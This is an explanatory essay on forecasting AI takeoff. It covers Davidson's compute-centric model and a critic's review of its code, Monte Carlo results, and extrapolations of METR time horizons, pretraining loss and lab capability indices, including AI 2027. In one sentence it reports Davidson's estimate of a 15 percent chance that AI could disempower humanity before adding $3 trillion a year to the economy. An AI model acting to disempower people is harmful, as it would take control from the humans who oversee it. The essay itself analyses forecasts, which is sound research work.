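At each small time step, the model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts this into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. It then calculates how much human researchers and AI together improve chips and algorithms, and how much the economy grows. These determine the effective compute available at the next step. Davidson's best guess is that AI can do 20 percent of tasks after a training run of 10³² effective FLOP and all of them after one of 10³⁶. The effective FLOP gap is therefore 10,000-fold, or 4 OOMs.

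The evidence for that figure is weak, and Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs possible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to close the gap, which suggests 5 OOMs. Extrapolating from the correlation between brain size and IQ suggests about 2 OOMs. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an assessment of a draft, objects that several of these estimates are lower bounds. Comparisons of brains place intelligence on a single scale, but some jobs are far easier for AI than others. The reviewer would therefore use the largest lower bound instead of averaging the estimates, and suspects the true gap is wider than Davidson's estimate.

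AI speeds up research in the model before it can do all of it. If AI automates half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. AI can also do much more of its own half than people used to, but the tasks left to people hold back the total. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by something between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³,

where the upper limit reflects Davidson's guess about how severe the bottleneck is. Automating 20 percent multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating 75 percent by 4 to 64.

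In the model, spending also grows faster once AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, because investors "wake up" to its potential. The share of the world's AI chips that developers use for the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a cap.

With a 4-OOM gap, takeoff in the model lasts about 12 years without help from AI and about 5 years with it. Davidson estimates that help from earlier AI systems also brings AGI about six years closer than Bio Anchors would put it. Holding AI's contribution at zero therefore errs in the same direction for both outputs, making takeoff too slow and AGI too late.

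### A narrow gap brings AGI later

Davidson labels a value "aggressive" if it makes takeoff faster and "conservative" if it makes takeoff slower. But he warns in a footnote that "parameters that are “aggressive” for takeoff speed are sometimes “conservative” for AI timelines". His example is a narrow gap with the training requirement for AGI held fixed, which makes takeoff faster but AGI later.

A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until AI can do 20 percent of tasks, and then by an average of 1 OOM a year because AI is helping. The second rate is 2.5 times the first, which is about the speed-up Davidson found in his simulations.

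| Distance to AGI | Effective FLOP gap | AI can do 20 percent of tasks after | Takeoff lasts | AGI arrives after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 15 years | 4 years | 19 years |
| 10 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 20 years | 2 years | 22 years |
| 8 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 15 years | 2 years | 17 years |

In the first two rows, AGI is equally hard to build. Narrowing the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 means that AI has to get closer to AGI before it can do much useful research. Developers go without its help for five more years, so AGI arrives three years later even though takeoff is two years shorter. That is 1.5 years of delay for each year cut from takeoff, and Davidson reports the same ratio from the full model in his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In the simplified version, the ratio depends only on how much AI speeds up progress. If AI makes progress k times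 as fast, each year cut from takeoff delays AGI by k − 1 years.

The protective assumption depends on when people would start to prepare. A government that starts now and needs 20 years should assume the wide gap, because AGI then arrives in 19 years. If it will act only when AI can visibly do a fifth of cognitive work, it should assume the narrow gap, which leaves it two years instead of four.

The reviewer called the link between a narrow gap and a later date counter-intuitive and recommended pointing it out wherever it comes up, including in comparisons between "more aggressive" and "less aggressive" scenarios. That seems wise, since a reader would expect an aggressive scenario to be early as well as fast.

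### Easier AGI is both earlier and faster

The third row also has a narrow gap, but AI that can do 20 percent of tasks is as far away as in the first row, and AGI is easier to reach. AGI arrives two years earlier than in the first row, and takeoff is again two years shorter. So narrowing the gap by 2 OOMs can delay AGI by three years or bring it forward by two, depending on which end the forecaster holds fixed.

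In Davidson's simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when AGI is easier to build, for two reasons. If AGI needs only a few orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest training run, the gap can't be wider than that. Developers would also still be using a small share of the world's chips for their largest run when takeoff began, so they could cross much of the gap quickly by increasing that share. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for AGI from about 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹, the median date for automating all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

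An older argument about takeoff also depended on what was held fixed. In a 2018 blog post, Paul Christiano wrote that "slower takeoff means faster progress", since a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky (2021) thought this phrasing was disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come at a later date. Those effects come earlier only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, which is "not a fixed point in time" because it depends on what one believes about how intelligence grows with scale.

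Both can be right. Christiano's claim holds for the first two rows, where the slow takeoff brings powerful AI five years sooner. But someone who expects a fast takeoff may also think AGI needs less compute, as in the third row. Compared with that forecast, the slow takeoff in the first row brings powerful AI no sooner and AGI two years later.

Even if AGI is very hard to build, AI that adds trillions to the economy might be much easier, and the investment and research help it brings could soon lead to AGI. Davidson therefore thinks AGI will probably arrive as late as 2060 only if its training requirement is very high and the gap between economically valuable AI and AGI is narrow. In his framework, someone who predicts a late date for AGI should usually also expect little time between AI that is merely very useful and AI that can do everything.

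### How the code linked hard tasks to easy ones

The model needs a training requirement for every share of tasks, including those below 20 percent. A critic who read the code found that it derives all of them from the AGI requirement and the gap. It takes the seventh root of the gap, here called u, and then calculates

requirement for 5 percent of tasks = AGI requirement / u^9.5.

The exponent is 9.5 for 5 percent of tasks, 8.5 for 10 percent, 7 for 20 percent and 4 for 50 percent. In Davidson's best guess the gap is 10⁴, so u⁷ = 10⁴ and u is about 10^0.57. The requirement for 5 percent of tasks is then 10^(36 − 9.5 × 0.57), or about 10^30.6 FLOP.

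Now suppose a forecaster decides that AGI is a thousand times harder, at 10³⁹ FLOP, but has learned nothing new about the easiest 20 percent of tasks, which still need 10³². The gap grows to 10⁷ and u to 10. The requirement for 5 percent of tasks falls to 10^(39 − 9.5), or 10^29.5, less than a tenth of what it was.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Best guess | AGI harder, original code | AGI harder, critic's version |
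| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 10 percent | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 20 percent | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50 percent | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 100 percent | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |

Investors start spending heavily once AI can do 6 percent of tasks, and the requirement for reaching that level falls by about one order of magnitude. The investment boom therefore starts about 2.5 years sooner, even though the forecaster's only change was to become more pessimistic about the hardest tasks.

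Some evidence should not have this effect. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the computer game StarCraft, is about the same size as the early language model GPT-1 but took roughly 20,000 times as much compute to train. A forecaster might conclude that language models will be enough for the first 20 percent of tasks, while the rest will require compute-intensive training like AlphaStar's. That is a reason to raise the requirement for AGI, but not to lower the requirement for simple office work.

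The critic's fix sets the compute needed for easy tasks relative to the 20 percent level, so AI that can do 5 percent of tasks always needs 3.7 percent as much compute as AI that can do 20 percent. That ratio matches Davidson's best guess. Investors then start ramping up spending at the same time as before, and takeoff to the harder AGI lasts 11 years, instead of 8.6 in the original code. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the early thresholds, though, because the new formula also makes the halfway point about 50 times harder to reach.

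In a second example, a trick turns AI that can do 20 percent of tasks into AGI with almost no extra compute. The gap shrinks to nothing, so u is 1, and in the original code every task needs the same 10³² FLOP. As a result, investors wake up three years later than in the best guess, and AGI comes only a little over a year sooner. In the repaired version, investors wake up on the best-guess schedule and AGI comes 3.4 years sooner. The trick should bring AGI closer, but in the original code the investors' later wake-up, which has nothing to do with the trick, cancels most of that gain.

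According to the critic, Davidson's defence of the original formula is that if the hard tasks are close together in difficulty, the easy ones probably are too. That would be reasonable if a forecaster changed the gap after learning something about tasks in general, such as how much AI's abilities vary from one job to another, but not if the new evidence concerned only the hardest tasks.

### When one cause changes several inputs

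The critic's wider objection would remain even if the code had no such problem. Davidson estimates the trade-off between takeoff speed and date by changing the gap and holding every other input fixed. In reality, whatever made takeoff slower might also change the other inputs.

If businesses and laboratories find it unexpectedly hard to use AI for anything beyond the first 20 percent of tasks, the gap widens, which in the model brings AGI closer. But the same obstacles could make AI a poorer substitute for researchers and make it unprofitable to run AI systems that need a lot of computation per question.

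The critic changed all three inputs at once and left the AGI requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP. The first change widened the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷. The second lowered the elasticity of substitution between research tasks from about 0.67 to 0.44, which reduces the largest possible gain from automating half of them from eightfold to about 3.5-fold. The third stopped AI from making up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. With these settings, takeoff was slower and AGI came later, contrary to Davidson's rule.

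Changing only the gap is the same mistake as holding algorithmic progress fixed while compute stops growing. Davidson's rule still holds if nothing else changes, so the critic's result doesn't refute it. But someone who learns that takeoff will be slow needs to know why before concluding that AGI will be early.

### Ten thousand simulations

Davidson dealt with part of this problem with a *Monte Carlo* analysis, which runs a model many times with randomly chosen inputs. He gave each input a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. In each of 10,000 runs, an input had an even chance of falling between the conservative value and the best guess or between the best guess and the aggressive value.

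He also made some inputs move together. If investment in one part of AI grew quickly, it usually grew quickly in the others. Harder AGI tended to come with a wider gap. It also tended to come with slower growth in investment, because developers would already be spending more by the time they approached it. Finally, he redrew the inputs, apart from the AGI requirement, whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

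| Percentile | Full automation, median requirement 10³⁶ | Length of takeoff | Full automation, median requirement 10³¹ | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 2029.6 | 0.8 years | 2027.0 | 0.5 years |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2.9 years | 2033.7 | 1.7 years |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 7.6 years | 2044.1 | 3.9 years |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 years | 2054.9 | 6.1 years |

Crox's update of the growth rates suggests that the dates are now late, but the pattern across the runs is still informative. Early dates tend to go with fast takeoffs, because the difficulty of AGI varies so much and affects both. Yet if two runs differ only in the gap, the one with the later date has the faster takeoff. A reader of the overall results could therefore conclude that a late AGI will be gradual, even though changing the gap alone would suggest the opposite.

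Even the median dates can mislead readers about the length of takeoff. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the model's results page, gives 2038.3 as the median date for automating 20 percent of tasks. Subtracting that from 2043.3 gives five years, but the median takeoff is only 2.9. Unlike with averages, the difference between two medians generally doesn't equal the median difference, especially when a minority of takeoffs last for decades. Someone who read the two dates off a chart would expect about two more years of warning than the typical run provides.

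Davidson suspects that he made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme outcomes. On the other hand, no input could fall outside the range he chose for it. After allowing for what the model leaves out, he kept a median takeoff of three years but widened the distribution, with a 10 percent chance of less than about four months and a 10 percent chance of more than 20 years.

He then varied the inputs one at a time and ranked them by their effect on takeoff speed. The AGI requirement had the largest effect, followed by the gap, the penalty for running research in parallel, and the returns to software research. Lower-ranked inputs included the relative ease of automating AI research and how much AI can compensate for less training by thinking for longer.

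*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI's introduction to its website for the model, calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". The reviewer wanted to see each input's effect averaged over many values of the others, and the combined effect of each pair of inputs.

Changing only the gap in Davidson's model keeps the AGI requirement fixed and moves the 20 percent requirement. If Davidson had built the model around the 20 percent requirement instead, the same test would have moved the AGI requirement, and a narrower gap would have brought AGI sooner. The sign of an input's effect in a sensitivity test can therefore depend on which pair of numbers the modeller chose to describe the same thing, and running the model more times wouldn't change that.

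### Continuous progress can still be fast

None of these simulations contains a sudden leap in AI's abilities. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with what people would have expected from past progress, in which no single project gets far ahead of all earlier ones. It adds that a continuous takeoff doesn't have to be slow.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects the effective compute in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. At those rates, developers would cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in two to six years, and a gap of 1 OOM in six to eighteen months.

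A gap that small is possible. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a neural network three times as large, trained on three times as much data, takes roughly ten times as much compute. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20 percent of human cognitive tasks even after evolving for the purpose, a tenfold increase in compute might be enough to go from less than 20 percent of those tasks to all of them. Partly automating a job is also awkward, because companies have to reorganise the work around what the machine can't do, and that typically takes decades. AI that a company could easily use for a fifth of the work may therefore be nearly as hard to build as AI that could do all of it.

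There is also good evidence for a wide gap. Machines may already have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that are far from able to automate the rest. AI could likewise take over tasks that benefit from memory and tireless attention long before it could do the others. Davidson thinks there is about a 40 percent chance that takeoff lasts more than five years. Assuming progress is continuous, he thinks there is about a 15 percent chance that it lasts less than one year.

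The word "slow" adds to the confusion because people also use it to mean "smooth". Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The results page puts the probability of a slow takeoff at 74 percent, apparently by that definition, although the median takeoff in the same simulations lasts less than three years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* weakly predicts that a smooth takeoff would be faster in calendar time than a sharp one. The reason is that AI contributes to AI research from early on in a smooth takeoff, but hardly contributes until near the end of a sharp one. That early contribution is also why a wide gap brings AGI sooner in Davidson's model.

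The model tracks what AI could readily do and leaves out delays in putting it to work. Davidson expects real delays to postpone AGI and lengthen takeoff, since early systems would help less with research. But if companies take longer to adopt weak AI than strong AI, the effects of both will arrive closer together. He partly allowed for this by choosing a narrower gap. The reviewer doubted that a narrower gap was an adequate substitute for modelling the delays, because runaway growth also requires the delays to shrink towards zero, and a model could get the length of takeoff right but its course wrong.

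Davidson guesses that, if AI does what its developers intend, it would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to being able to do all of them, but the economy would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20 percent of tasks to using it for more than 95 percent. He also thinks there is about a 15 percent chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy. He estimates that AI would add roughly that much by automating 6 percent of cognitive tasks, the point at which investment in AI starts growing faster in his model.

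## Assuming that trends stay smooth

Forecasters who distrust detailed takeoff models often just extend a trend line. This method assumes more than it seems to, because they still have to choose a measure of progress, a start date for the trend and a shape for the curve. Different reasonable choices can produce forecasts that differ more than twentyfold after three years.

### Seven hours or 47

The best-known trend line comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the task length at which an AI has a 50 percent chance of success, and found that it had doubled about every seven months. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the AI the same tasks and fits a curve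 to the AI's chance of success at each length.

The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon 20 months after March 2025 should be

2^(20/d) hours.

The seven-month doubling time gives about 7 hours and the 3.6-month one gives about 47. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours. A forecast made in March 2025 on the status-quo assumption that the old trend would continue would have been almost four times too low. Getting from 1 hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

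But that comparison mixes two sets of tasks. METR had warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set, so it added longer and harder tasks. If AI finds the new tasks harder than old ones of the same length, the best model of March 2025 would have had a horizon of less than an hour on them. If that horizon would have been 30 minutes, then the horizon grew 54-fold, doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 4.2. So 27 hours doesn't show that 47 was too high. To find out whether it was, one would have to compare the old and new models on the same tasks.

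The 27-hour figure also covers only tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that required more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in programming could continue for years and still not help us predict when AI will be good at choosing what to research.

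### Where the trend begins

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave three doubling times for the same series, each for a different period (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). The table projects three years of growth from a one-hour horizon, using each of these doubling times and METR's latest figure.

| Trend that the forecaster extends | Doubling time | Horizon after three years |
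| --- | --- | --- |
| The historical trend | 210 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 60 hours |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 280 hours |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1,000 hours |

Each row continues a past trend. The first row ends with AI that can do about a week's work, and the last with AI that can do half a year's.

Estimating a trend over a longer period averages out more noise but makes the estimate slower to reflect a real change in pace. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that AI might reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been a little faster than the historical rate.

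Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made both kinds of error within a few months. In early 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month after publishing her forecasts for 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that they "already feel much too conservative", and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. By November, METR's highest reading was 27 hours. That is above what the old trend implied but far below her revised guess, which now looks too high unless the harder tasks account for the difference.

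### A measure that stood still and then jumped

Another measure of progress, besides the time horizon, is *pretraining loss*. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training and before developers teach it to follow instructions or solve problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use it as a shared measure.

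*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to 13 of the models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls further in nine months than it did in five years at the old one.

Someone who had watched only pretraining loss would have missed most of the progress before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon went from minutes to hours. OpenAI was improving its models mainly with *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model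 capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage.

The bend may also be less of a break than it looks. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the obvious explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress was unusually slow during the flat stretch and unusually fast during the steep one. From late 2022 to late 2026, the fitted line falls by an average of a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old slope and a third of the new one. A forecaster who accepts gw's explanation should extend something like that average.

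Mowshowitz also reports worries about the measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and from GPT-4 to GPT-4o it changed how its models split text into units. That change might distort the early part of the line, but it came in 2024, so it can't have produced a bend in 2026.

In late 2026, OpenAI's loss suggests a sharp acceleration in progress, but two broader measures of ability suggest a steadier trend over the same months. These are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and a similar METR index called MCI. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, which could explain why loss broke from its trend and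 the indices didn't.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR also studied Anthropic, using internal data about its models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's central estimate that capabilities advanced roughly twice as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

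The public evidence is a version of ECI that Anthropic keeps for its own models, and several people who have looked at it disagree about the shape of the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) expected a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a moderate acceleration, and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz grants that the data from public models alone could fit a jump with no change in slope, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

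The choice of shape has little effect on how well the line fits past data but a large effect on the forecast. The recent slope is about 29 index points a year, so the earlier slope was about 14.5. The table shows the gain over the next two years for four possible continuations of the trend.

| What happens next | Gain over two years |
| --- | --- |
| The jump is over and the old slope returns | 29 points |
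| The slope is 1.63 times the old one | 47 points |
| The slope stays at twice the old one | 58 points |
| The slope doubles again after one year | 87 points |

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, gives a reason to doubt the last row. OpenAI's models had a break in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and their slope also roughly doubled, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's break in late 2025 may be the same speed-up arriving later. If so, two companies have each sped up once, and the leading edge of the industry has not sped up twice to reach four times its original pace.

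If that is right, a steady new slope is a better forecast than further acceleration. METR's attribution to AI research supports further acceleration, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

Even a steady new slope would require AI to keep adding more to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double total progress, since they are only one source of it. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in research, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive, because the gain in algorithms would then be the square root of the gain in labour productivity. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while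 the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep the pace at double. Cotra guesses that the gain in labour productivity is now around tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

A forecaster who holds the doubled slope fixed therefore assumes that AI's contribution to research will keep growing just enough to offset the slowdown as discoveries get harder. If it grows faster than that, progress accelerates. Cotra says a naive extrapolation would then imply superintelligence within a year.

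### Google's steady index

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

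Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than an index, but the index covered an earlier period. AI could also have contributed a lot without changing the slope if it made up for discoveries getting harder.

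In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses AI companies' internal data to argue that popular extrapolations are far too high. At an 80 percent success rate, he finds that time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

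This is good evidence that a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean AI can take over 27 hours of a researcher's work, but its implications for the trend are less clear. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. But OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. A forecaster could start from a much lower level than METR's and still expect rapid growth.

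### AI 2027 and the curve that reaches infinity

So far, the main danger has been assuming that progress would continue at its old rate when it was speeding up. But forecasters can also assume an acceleration that the data hardly support.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Part of the timelines model behind the scenario extrapolated METR's horizon, and one version assumed that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before.

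There is a sensible argument that the doubling time of AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can do) will shorten. An AI that can do one-day tasks may need new skills, such as planning, to do two-day tasks, but one that can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year project. And if an AI ever matches people at tasks of any length, its horizon is in effect infinite, which it could never become with a constant doubling time.

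With shrinking doublings, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + ... = 10T.

If T is 4.5 months, that is 45 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the physicist who blogs as titotal objected that the accelerating curve fitted past data poorly and that the starting horizon had little effect on the result. The next table shows why the starting horizon has little effect, using a target of ten working years.

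| Horizon at the start | Each doubling 10 percent shorter | Every doubling takes 4.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 35 months | 64 months |
| 1 minute | 40 months | 91 months |
| 1 second | 42 months | 117 months |

In the accelerating version, AI that can do only one-second tasks is just seven months behind AI that can do one-hour tasks. Although the forecasters chose their settings for the AI of 2025, and nobody should enter a one-second horizon, this small gap means that measuring today's AI more accurately would hardly change the forecast. The result depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10 percent.

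METR's data also gave the curve little support. In its March 2025 paper, METR compared an exponential with a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity on a definite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better.

The forecasters accepted several of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but still thought acceleration plausible. In December 2025 they replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how compute, research labour and experiments drive progress. The new model predicted the full automation of coding several years later than the original had, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In 2026 they moved their dates earlier by more than a year. One of METR's researchers built a simpler version with eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, it predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development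 in about 2032.

New data haven't settled the dispute. When GPT-5 came out, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called its result strong evidence against the accelerating curve. GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, but the curve required four-hour tasks by the end of the year. By November 2026, Mowshowitz thought progress at Anthropic was several months ahead of AI 2027, while Naam estimated that the scenario's time horizons were more than 100 times longer than those inside OpenAI and Google.

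Exponential and superexponential trends can look alike at first. If AI's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 47 hours after 20 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, it reaches 48 hours. No test of AI's abilities could distinguish 47 hours from 48. After another 20 months, the first trend reaches just over one working year and the second more than 900.

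### Telling a new slope from noise

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* made this objection to people who had found two slopes in the data. The improvement in fit therefore has to be large enough to justify the extra parameters.

Statisticians often use the Bayesian information criterion to decide whether adding a bend to a trend is justified. It penalizes each added parameter by an amount that depends on the number of data points. A bend adds two parameters, the second slope and the date of the change. With 13 points, as in OpenAI's loss data, the bend has to reduce the sum of squared errors by about a third to be worth including. Even this threshold is lenient, since someone who can put the bend anywhere will often find a place where it improves the fit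 by chance.

Real changes in a trend also take time to detect. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the new trend gains about 0.11 doublings on the old one each month, so it takes more than nine months to get a factor of two ahead. If a single measurement can easily be off by a factor of two, a forecaster may have to wait most of a year to be confident of the change.

Errors that affect every measurement equally matter less to the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The analysis couldn't test for one bias that might change the slope. If the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more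 skilled, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the horizons of newer models would be too low.

A trend can also bend because equal steps on its scale aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This might explain some fast doublings while AI time horizons were in that range. It can't explain the fast doublings since March 2025, when the best horizon was already about an hour.

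*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* takes the objection further. It argues that benchmark scores may tell us only which of two models is better, not by how much. If so, whether AI is accelerating depends on the scale chosen for the vertical axis. This is a serious problem for claims about general ability, but less so for people who care about the measure itself. For example, a company that wants to hand week-long programming tasks to AI can ask when AI will complete them, regardless of how the axis is scaled.

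It helps to look for the same break in measures with different weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three. The exception was an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, for which a single straight line was the best fit. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, the acceleration would be real but narrower than it appears from the other three measures.

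Statistics can show that a slope changed, but forecasters also need to know whether the cause will last. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that growth was faster in 2025 because developers rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning until it used about as much compute as pretraining. Growth would then return to the old slope, leaving the trend less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the cause is instead AI's own contribution to research, the faster growth has no such natural stopping point.

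### Whether to damp the trend

Armstrong and colleagues' "Golden Rule of Forecasting" found that shrinking a trend towards no change usually makes forecasts more accurate. For AI, whether to do this matters a great deal. The next table starts from METR's 27 hours in November 2026 and goes three years ahead.

| Assumption | Horizon in November 2029 |
| --- | --- |
| Doubling time goes back to 7 months | About 950 hours, or half a working year |
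| Growth starts from the current pace and slows by a fifth each year | About 2,500 hours, or just over one working year |
| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | About 28,000 hours, or 14 working years |
| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time | Infinite |

Forecasters have good reasons to damp the trend. Several of the proposed causes of the recent speed-up can happen only once, and OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly after 2028. People also pay most attention to a trend when it is unusually steep, and an unusually steep stretch tends to be followed by a flatter one.

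But someone who damped the seven-month trend in March 2025 would have forecast less than 7 hours for November 2026, and been even further off than someone who extended it. The evidence for damping comes mostly from sales and economic series, where the product doesn't help design the next one.

The growth rate that the forecaster damps towards also matters. Shrinking growth towards zero implies that AI will eventually stop improving, while shrinking it towards the seven-month trend implies only that the recent speed-up will fade, which the one-off explanations support. Fitting a curve that levels off is riskier still. METR declined to do this because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. Without one, small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. IHME's curves for Covid-19 deaths had a similar weakness.

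Some damping towards the longer trend seems sensible for a single best guess. Damping also works as an a fortiori assumption for someone arguing that AI will soon handle long software projects, since even the damped forecast reaches a horizon of one working year by late 2029. But it isn't protective for a government that needs three years to prepare for such AI, because at a constant 3.6-month doubling time the horizon would pass one working year in the second half of 2028.

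## Assuming no new paradigm

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that nobody will replace the method behind it. Since about 2010, AI has advanced mainly through *deep learning*, the training of large neural networks with many layers. Steady algorithmic progress reduces the computation deep learning needs to reach a given level of performance. A *paradigm shift* would replace deep learning, or change it so much that old measurements of the computation it needs no longer apply.

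Cotra made a similar distinction in a passage of Bio Anchors that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Incremental progress comes from gradually improving designs and learning methods, while "breakthrough" progress makes an impossible task feasible.

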